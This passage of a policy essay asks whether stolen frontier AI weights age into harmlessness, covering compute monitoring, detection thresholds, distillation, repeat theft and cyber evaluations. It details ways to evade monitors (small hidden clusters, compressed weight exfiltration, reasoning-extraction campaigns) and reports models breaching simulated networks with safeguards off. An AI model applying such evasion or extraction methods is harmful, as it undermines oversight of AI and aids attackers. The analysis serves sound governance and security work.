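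Network traffic would help monitors distinguish training from inference. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate users, so Scher and Thiergart's limit on data flow would block large training runs but not inference. But most of that traffic stays inside the data centre, and monitors would need the owner's agreement to install anything that reads it.

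With the owner's agreement, the prospects are better. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They made four assumptions that are deliberately pessimistic:

- Developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
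- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

The favourable verdict is more credible because it holds under these assumptions, but it depends on a lot of construction. One scheme needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres, plus a shared data centre that both sides have checked, where they can test each other's records without seeing each other's secrets.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are similarly hopeful about the long run in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider only computation that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A successor trained with 10^27 FLOP falls well within that scope, since five thousand H100s running for six months perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, any one of which could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully.

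Three of the layers are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could set these up with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Of the six, Baker and colleagues describe only national intelligence as something a government might manage without an agreement.

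Stolen models age so fast that the time needed to set up monitoring matters a great deal. Scher and Thiergart believe that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if a state let them in, and that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But on METR's latest trend, the frontier's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. A state that stole a model this winter would want a successor long before the devices were installed, so the monitoring regime would have to be in place before the theft to catch the successor's training run.

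### What exists in December 2026

Current laws mostly require companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Between them, Californian and EU law require companies to report incidents, evaluate models, manage risks and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 also requires companies to publish how they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities (United States Studies Centre, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*). The EU's AI Act presumptively applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models from 10^25 FLOP. METR's *Notes* list New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as further rules for frontier developers.

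These laws bind only the companies under their jurisdiction, so a hostile state's intelligence service will not report a model it is training. Even for companies, according to the UN brief, self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The laws could still help indirectly, because a government that knows how large its own companies' training runs have become has a better idea of what size of foreign run to look for.

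Some outside monitoring does take place. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced an open database that uses satellite images and permits to track the computing power, electricity use and construction of large AI data centres. At its launch it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so 15% is a poor guide to what a full search would find. Its method also draws on public documents, which are scarcer in a closed country. Governments with spy satellites and informants presumably see more, but they don't publish how much.

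The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not yet arranged any monitoring. After their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, and neither mentions inspections or limits on training. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

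The November meeting in Shenzhen doesn't seem to have changed this. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange wouldn't give either side access to the other's data centres. The same article says President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

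Verification is still only a recommendation from outsiders. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to "prepare verification measures" for the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. Barnett lists states refusing international verification as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but considers it reversible, unlike most of the technical ways.

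The claim that ageing makes monitoring effective again therefore holds only if monitors can observe the thief's own chips. No regime gives them that access in the states most capable of stealing a frontier model and training its successor. The claim is more plausible for a thief with no AI industry, who would have to buy or rent 80,000 chip-years from a few suppliers. An order of that size would be conspicuous even without a treaty. But such a thief is also the least likely to try to train a successor.

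### How a fixed threshold loosens

Even if states agreed to look for every training run above a fixed number of operations, more efficient algorithms would reduce the operations needed for any given capability each year, so more runs that reach it could fall below the threshold. If a result takes C operations today and efficiency improves r-fold a year, the same result takes C/r^t operations after t years, which is a tenfold drop every ln 10 / ln r years.

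At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. A result that needs 10^27 FLOP today would therefore need only 10^26 FLOP, SB 53's threshold, by early 2029 and 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by early 2031.

The threefold rate is only an assumption, and published estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differed by an order of magnitude, more than those for any other input to the model.

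The table shows how much depends on the rate, using the example of a result that needs 10^27 FLOP in December 2026. A thief would need about 160,000 H100s to finish that training run within six months.

| Yearly efficiency improvement | Time until the result needs only 10^26 FLOP | H100s needed for a six-month run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 40,000 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 18,000 |
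| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4,400 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 44 |

With threefold progress, the site needed after two years is still large enough for satellites to find if nobody is hiding it, but with sixfold progress it is too small. Both estimates are credible, and whether satellite detection, the most dependable way to find a site without consent, still works at the end of 2028 depends on which is right.

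The sixtyfold row is the highest estimate, and planning around it would be a mistake because estimates taken from individual models can be badly wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce an apparent improvement of 5^12 times a year, or more than 200 million.

There may also be no single rate at which efficiency improves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. It finds that the improvement depends heavily on the size of the run, and could be as little as 20-fold over the decade for very small ones. At the scale of 2023's runs, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale). If progress comes in jumps like that, a threshold that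 seemed to have years of margin could lose most of it at once. A thief who used the stolen model to speed up research could also beat the average rate.

Legislators can respond by lowering the threshold, which is much easier than improving what satellites can detect. Of eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a set number of operations: 10^27 in two proposals, 10^25 in one and 10^24 in another. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a result that needs 10^27 operations today would take 6.3 years to fall below the strictest of these limits. But a run of 10^24 operations occupies only about 160 H100s for six months, and no satellite would pick out a site that small.

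Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, a regime first loses its ability to find hidden sites. Tracking new chips and watching known data centres hold up better, because inspectors deal with each chip individually however small the forbidden run becomes. Governments could also slow the progress that lowers the threshold. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including some aimed at covert projects. Barnett expects that verifying research restrictions may be challenging, and that ruling out a state-run research programme could be difficult in much the same way as inspecting hardware. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified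 research.

The calculation so far has assumed a fixed target, such as matching the stolen model, but the target moves if the thief wants to stay near the frontier. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, the rate Ord gave for 2020 to 2024, and efficiency improves threefold a year, matching last year's frontier takes one-fifteenth of the compute of today's largest run. Last year's largest run used a fifth as much compute, and better methods now need only a third of that.

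If the largest run today is 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26, a thief willing to trail by a year needs a run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the threshold. Trailing by only six months takes about 2.6 × 10^26, which is over it. A year later, both runs would have to be five times larger, so both would exceed the threshold.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes better at catching someone who tries to keep up with a growing frontier, and worse at catching someone who wants one particular ability. This supports the ageing argument where thieves care about their position relative to rivals, as in competition between states. That support holds only if training runs keep growing and the thief needs to train a new model from scratch, though post-training the stolen one might be enough.

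### Seeing the run in time

Detecting a violation is useful only while somebody can still respond to it. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are "early and reliable". They use "early" to mean that monitors notice a violation before the state gains any meaningful advantage from it, and "reliable" to mean that monitors would be very likely to notice it.

Monitors need to detect a training run before it finishes, because nobody can undo it afterwards. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and other states may be unable to verify that the owner has deleted every copy. Monitors who discover the run a week after it ends learn who holds the successor. That is useful, and more than the register showed after the original theft, but they still face the same problem of a dangerous model held by someone who should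 not have it.

In an example with invented numbers, monitors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a hidden site, and governments need four months to respond through diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage. If the training run takes ten months, monitors have a 65% chance of noticing it before it finishes, but only a 47% chance of noticing it early enough for governments to respond. If monitors could also have spotted the site during six months of construction, the chance of noticing it early enough rises to 72%. Watching chip deliveries and building work is therefore worth more than recognising the training run, and governments can do at least some of it without consent.

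There seems to be no well-founded public estimate of how long covert projects stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most detailed figures, but they give sizes rather than durations. How long a project stays hidden depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to estimate from public information. The time the thief would need is easier to estimate. A 100,000-chip cluster would have to escape notice while it was being built and then for the nine and a half months it would take to complete 10^27 FLOP.

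Better algorithms shorten that period too. After two years of threefold progress, the same cluster could reach the same result in about a month. Few governments could confirm a suspicion, agree on a response and carry it out in that time. Most would have to act before the run started, knowing that the cluster existed but perhaps not what its owner meant to do with it.

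## Staying near the frontier by updating, distilling or stealing again

Being able to detect a thief training a successor matters only if the thief has to train one. The thief might instead update the stolen model with a little more training, give it more computing power for each task, train it on answers from newer public models, or steal the developer's next model. Stealing again would contradict premise 1, that the theft happens once. If one of the other methods works well enough, premise 4 is false, because the thief can catch up without a large training run.

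### Training the stolen model further

Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of post-training, the training that follows the initial run (pre-training). The model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as solving maths problems or writing programs, and training adjusts its weights to make successful approaches more likely. A thief who has some chips, a supply of tasks and skilled people can do the same to stolen weights.

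In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that further training can greatly improve an existing model with relatively little compute. It took its own pre-trained V3 model and applied only reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on the resulting R1 models, the score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The run used 512 chips for about eight days, or roughly 100,000 chip-hours. That is less than 4% of the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek had reported for training V3.

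A thief should expect a smaller gain than DeepSeek got, because DeepSeek started from a model with no post-training. The developer of a stolen frontier model has already made the easy improvements. The thief would have to invent harder tasks and reliable ways of grading them, while competing with the people who built the model.

DeepSeek is also the closest public case of a developer keeping an old model current over a longer period. It released V3 in December 2024 and spent 2025 training the same weights further instead of starting again. In August it added about 840 billion tokens of training to the original 14.8 trillion. In December 2025 it released V3.2, which it described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, then four months old. By that account, DeepSeek stayed within about four months of the public frontier with a year-old base model. Post-training may not explain all of this, since US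 agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models throughout that year, but a thief could also distil them.

The size of the update needed depends on how much of a frontier model's training happens after pre-training, and that share has risen quickly. DeepSeek put post-training at about 0.2% of V3's chip-hours in 2024. A year later, it put post-training for V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training, which would make post-training about half of the total. Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the leading closed models of 2026.

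The table gives the size of the update for a thief who holds a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train.

| Update as a share of the original run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, as in DeepSeek's R1 experiment | 4 × 10^25 | 6,400 |
| 10%, DeepSeek's lower bound for V3.2 | 10^26 | 16,000 |
| One third | 3.3 × 10^26 | 53,000 |
| One half, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 implies | 5 × 10^26 | 80,000 |

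Satellites can reliably recognise data centres only from around 10,000 H100s upwards. A thief could therefore make the 4% update at one hidden site, while an update on the scale of Grok 4's reinforcement learning would itself be a large run. Premise 4 is stronger than the R1 experiment suggests, because the leaders now spend so heavily on post-training that matching them is no longer cheap. But reinforcement learning is harder for monitors to tell from ordinary use than pre-training is, because most of its computation is inference, spent on the model's attempts at tasks.

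The EU and California treat modified models differently. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company could therefore use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to update a 10^27 FLOP model without becoming its provider, which is 33 times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 instead adds the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, so a model above 10^26 FLOP stays above it however small the update.

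No thief will comply with either law, but a treaty would have to choose between the same two approaches. California's is better in theory, since it would make any further training of a stolen frontier model a violation. But it doesn't help inspectors find the violation, because they can count only the operations that the thief's own chips perform, and the original 10^27 operations took place in somebody else's data centre. Europe's approach would permit most of the updates in the table outright.

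The pre-trained model limits how much further training can achieve. Larger initial runs still help, so a thief who only updates a stolen model should eventually fall behind developers who keep building bigger ones. DeepSeek's year of updating V3 suggests that this can take more than twelve months. But that is one case, from a period when many developers were gaining more from post-training than from larger runs, and it may not repeat.

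### More inference on each task

An old model can partly catch up with the frontier without further training by using more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference on a task is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. To apply this to an ageing model, suppose that the frontier's effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 15-fold a year. This rate is an assumption that combines the fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency used earlier.

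After t years, the thief's model then has 1/15^t of the frontier's effective compute and needs 15^(t/0.7) times as much inference per task to compensate, or about 48 times as much after one year. Ord's 0.7 is from the middle of a range. The studies behind it found that a tenfold increase in inference is often worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training. The table shows how much the inference multiple varies across that range.

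| Age of the stolen model | Inference needed if the exchange rate is 1 | If it is 0.7 | If it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 7 times | 15 times |
| 12 months | 15 times | 48 times | 225 times |
| 24 months | 225 times | 2,300 times | 51,000 times |

A thief with a modest number of chips could manage 48 times the inference if it had only a short list of important jobs. For a model with a trillion weights, a programming task that normally needs a million tokens occupies one H100 for nearly three hours at 20% of the chip's peak speed. With 48 times the inference, the task takes five and a half days on one chip, so a hidden site with 5,000 H100s could still finish about 900 such tasks a day. After two years, at 2,300 times the inference, the same site would finish about 19 a day. That might be enough for a spy agency looking for flaws in a rival's software, but not for running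 an economy or a large research programme.

The calculation also assumes that extra inference keeps improving results, but Ord cautions that many techniques reach a plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might not be able to use most of it well. Ord adds, however, that companies were raising these limits very quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The thief gets only the part of that progress that is in the stolen weights, and has to reproduce or steal any later advances.

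According to Ord, extra inference helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. The frontier has been moving fastest in these areas, so the technique is most useful where the thief's model ages most. With 48 times the inference, a year-old model should match the newest model as it is ordinarily used, but the newest model's owners can also spend more on inference whenever a task is important enough.

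None of this requires anything that training monitoring is meant to detect. Ord concludes that inference could break the whole strategy of governing AI by training compute. In his example, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained on 10^27 if given 10,000 times the inference (10^26.8 by the 0.7 rule). A stolen frontier model was trained on far more than 10^24 FLOP, so the thief needs a much smaller increase in inference to keep up with the frontier for a while.

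### Distilling newer public models

A thief can also improve an old model by training it on the answers of a newer one. Anyone who can buy access to the newer model, openly or through an intermediary, can collect its answers and worked reasoning. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about this practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer.

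Companies now do this on a far larger scale. In September 2026, three American security agencies published an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the models each allegedly distilled. China dismisses the advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models from mid-2025, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies wrote only one thing about the state's role, that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

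Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and the operators used the transcripts to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has lobbied for tighter controls on China, so it has reasons to describe the problem as serious, but only Anthropic can count the requests.

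As a rough estimate, if each exchange contains 5,000 useful tokens, the 151 million exchanges hold about 7.5 × 10^11 tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a trillion-weight model on them once needs about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half a percent of a 10^27 FLOP run, and 5,000 H100s could finish it in under a month. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the total would still be less than half of SB 53's threshold. Even the largest reported distillation effort is therefore too small for training-run monitors to find reliably.

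Sources disagree about how much distillation achieves. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's report adds that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, likewise wrote in a memorandum, described in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), that distillers get similar, cheaper models without the full capabilities of the American ones. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued these abilities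 may not last as companies get better at detecting and countering distillation.

The American official and the Chinese insiders both have an interest in their answers, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. All six companies in the advisory also train models of their own, so we can't tell from their progress what distillation would do by itself. The dispute matters less for weight theft than for export policy. A thief's student is a recent frontier model, so the usual objection to distillation, that the student is too weak to absorb everything the teacher can do, applies less. The stolen model probably needs only the last few months of improvement, much of which consists of the reasoning and programming skills that distillers have been collecting. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

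Distillation can keep a thief close to the public frontier but not the internal one, because the thief can distil only models it can query. Anthropic says that all the attacks it saw from seven Chinese laboratories since February targeted generally available models, and that it saw none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Unreleased models are otherwise the best ones to steal, but distillation can't improve them much until public models catch up. If a stolen model is four months ahead of anything on sale, that takes about four months.

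Distillation is easier to see than training in one respect. The teacher model's owner handles every request and can recognise a pattern like 3 million requests a day from a few thousand accounts. A government that wanted to know who was keeping an illicit model current might learn more from the sellers of AI access than from satellites. But the sellers' view is incomplete. Anthropic reports that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. It also says that laboratories buy saved conversations from resellers, in which case the developer sees only the reseller's customers, not the laboratory.

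Developers could respond by making the answers less useful for training. The American agencies suggest subtly altering what suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. Another common defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting that reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

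Updating and distilling together make premise 4 doubtful for a thief willing to stay several months behind the public frontier. DeepSeek has done roughly that without, as far as anyone knows, stealing anyone's weights. The premise remains plausible for a thief who wants to match the best unreleased models, because nobody sells access to those and the leading developers' own post-training now takes a lot of computation. That thief could instead steal again.

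### Stealing the next model

If the first theft worked, the simplest way to replace an ageing model is to steal a newer one. The ageing argument assumes that this won't happen, so it depends heavily on how well developers protect their weights.

RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a developer can keep out, and *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes each level. A developer at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders who have budgets of up to $1 million and perhaps ten experienced professionals. A developer at SL4 can stop the standard operations of state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which may take a year, spend $10 million on a target and employ about 100 people. States carry out more than 100 of these operations a year. A developer at SL5 can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which may involve up to $1 billion,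 1,000 people and several years of work.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with RAND's assessments, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but Anthropic's own risk report from August is consistent with the assessments. In it, Anthropic treats state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws as beyond what its safeguards can handle, and says that no frontier developer does better.

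If these ratings are right, an ordinary $10 million state operation has a reasonable chance of success, at about 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Criminals and hobbyists should find it much harder, but they may still be a concern. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of an Anthropic model, though such a break-in still falls far short of copying the weights.

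In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives the best case that developers can protect weights even from states. Brundage accepts that companies won't soon be able to guard everything, and thinks protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Some are probably still worth protecting for a while. Weights are easier to protect because they take up terabytes and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, since researchers and customers can send requests to a model without touching the file. A developer can keep the weights inside a data centre, require several people to approve any transfer, and let only certain kinds of data through the cables. Brundage compares weights to the secret keys behind internet commerce, which thieves rarely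 get even though some organisations have to use them constantly.

The size of the file matters because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the data centre. Dean measures security by whether an attacker could get the weights out within two months. For a two-terabyte file, limiting outgoing data to about 3 megabits a second would prevent that. Dean regards restricting fast connections out of data centres as the main difficulty in reaching SL3. A busy data centre can't cap all its traffic at 3 megabits a second, though, because 100 ordinary thousand-token answers a second use that much. It would have to distinguish answers from stolen weights disguised as answers, which is why Brundage wants equipment at both ends of each cable that lets only approved kinds of messages pass.

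Compression considerably weakens the upload limit. An attacker who accepts slow, laborious decompression can shrink a language model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A factor of 16 cuts the two months to less than four days, and a factor of 100 cuts them to about 14 hours. Models may also get smaller as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and less into size. If the developer's new model is a further-trained version of one the thief already has, the thief may need only the differences between them, which may compress even better. Upload limits would then be less effective against a repeat theft than against the first.

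I think Brundage is right that this is a solvable engineering problem that has not yet been solved. When Brundage wrote, the chips' features for processing data in encrypted form, which many experts consider essential to protecting weights, did not yet work at the scale of a production model. Rosen recommends measures such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access, but Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these could slow the development of new models. A company that is a few months ahead of its rivals has little desire to slow down. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should require companies to do more.

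Dean expected that a top-priority government effort, with a lot of help from advanced AI, would get a company from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 would take up to five years of research and development. If a developer finishes a new generation of models every six months, two to ten generations would be exposed before SL5 protection was ready.

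### How often a thief might succeed

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable state has a 30% chance of stealing each generation of model weights, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of stealing at least one generation is then 51% over two generations, 76% over four (1 − 0.7^4) and 97% over ten. Even a developer that usually prevents theft will probably fail at some point if the attacker keeps trying.

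The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent, and the ageing argument depends on what happens after the first success. A theft that the developer discovers should make the next one harder. Banerjee expected laboratories to tighten their security, and in Dean's forecast, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, the US government finds out within a month and steps in to help. An unnoticed theft makes the next one easier, because the thief may still have the same compromised employee, stolen credentials or hidden foothold in the network, and now knows where the weights are and how to get them out.

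The table shows the chance of at least one more theft over the next three generations. The 10% and 80% are again only illustrative.

| After the first theft | Chance of theft per generation | Chance of at least one more in three generations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds out and tightens its security | 10% | 27% |
| Nothing changes | 30% | 66% |
| The thief keeps undetected access | 80% | 99% |

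Premise 1 is therefore reasonable only if the developer discovers the theft. Detecting a theft matters about as much as preventing one, because the argument that ageing solves the problem depends on the thief being unable to steal newer weights later.

The odds of repeated theft could change. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. People with that background should be good at finding the compromised employees and stealthy intrusions that make repeated theft likely. Attackers are also improving, partly by using the same AI models.

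Regular thefts keep a thief's best model from ageing much. If a state steals a newly finished model every six months, its best model is never more than six months old and is three months old on average. If each model is already *a* months old when the thief copies it, the average age is *a* + 3 months. On METR's latest doubling time, the frontier's time horizon would be about 1.8 times the stolen model's when that model is three months old, and 3.2 times just before the next theft. With a single theft, the ratio would reach 10 after a year and keep growing.

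The effect on the register of training runs is worse than those averages suggest. If the thief steals again before the last stolen model has lost its value, the periods in which the register misses the thief overlap. Unreleased models keep their value for perhaps eight to eleven months, so a state that copies one twice a year, each time within two months of its completion, would always have a valuable model that the register missed, because the state had not trained it.

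## Harm from a model that is behind the frontier but still dangerous

Premise 3 of the ageing argument, that an outdated model is worth little, fits a thief who cares how the model ranks against others better than one who wants to do harm. A thief who wants to do harm only needs a model that is good enough for the task, and the task gets harder only when defenders improve their defences, whether or not they use a newer model to do so.

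The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated network with stronger security than one of the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into it in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra would probably be far behind the frontier by next winter, but it could still break into a network with the same defences.

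A stolen model's value for competing with the leading AI developers depends on how its abilities compare with the frontier's, which grow quickly. For misuse, the model stays dangerous as long as it is more capable than the task requires, given the defences in place at the time. Progress at the frontier reduces that danger only if it raises the level of ability required, which it does much more for some uses than for others.

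### How quickly different uses lose their value

Selling access to a stolen model loses its value fastest. Customers compare the model with whatever else is on sale, so R(t) is close to F(t), and the developer can undercut the thief. Banerjee allows one exception, an unreleased model that offers the best performance for its price, but that advantage would end once the developer released its best model. Selling the weights looks little better. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy them, and such countries usually have decent models already.

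A stolen model loses its value for cyberattacks more slowly and less evenly. Software companies can use an equal or newer model to find and fix the flaws that the stolen model would find, but many customers are slow to install the fixes. Suppose 10 million servers have a flaw, and each month half of those still vulnerable are fixed. After six months the thief has lost 98% of the targets, but about 156,000 servers are still open to attack.

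Newer models in other hands may do little to reduce the danger from an older model that can help make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that sufficiently capable models might make it quick to weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compared the defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid vaccines into production. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to everyone.

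The likelihood of such an attack is disputed. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one, and that most of the classic agents don't scale. The states most able to steal a frontier model also have their own biologists, so they need its help least. The greater worry is probably that the weights will reach people who do need the help. Banerjee mentions that activists who believe all AI should be open could steal a model and publish it, but doubts that a state would publish one, because other countries would then know about the theft.

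A stolen model also loses its usefulness for domestic repression slowly. If a government uses a model to read its citizens' messages, a better model in another country doesn't protect them. But the government may be able to do much of this work with models it can download for free or train domestically, in which case the theft didn't add much.

### What the strongest models of 2026 can do to a network

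There is more evidence about cyberattacks than about any other harmful use. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

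Mythos Preview also had limits. It could not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of that network rather than on the control systems themselves. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended companies, because the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

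The institute's estimates of the pace have quickly become outdated. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A later version of Mythos completed all the cyberattack simulations the institute had at the time.

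The Zero Energy results followed on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions against concluding that anyone with the public version could do this to a real company, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

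The point about safeguards is reassuring for public use, but a thief can escape or remove them, so a test with the safeguards off describes the thief's position fairly well. The other two reservations apply equally to a thief. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still took the result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

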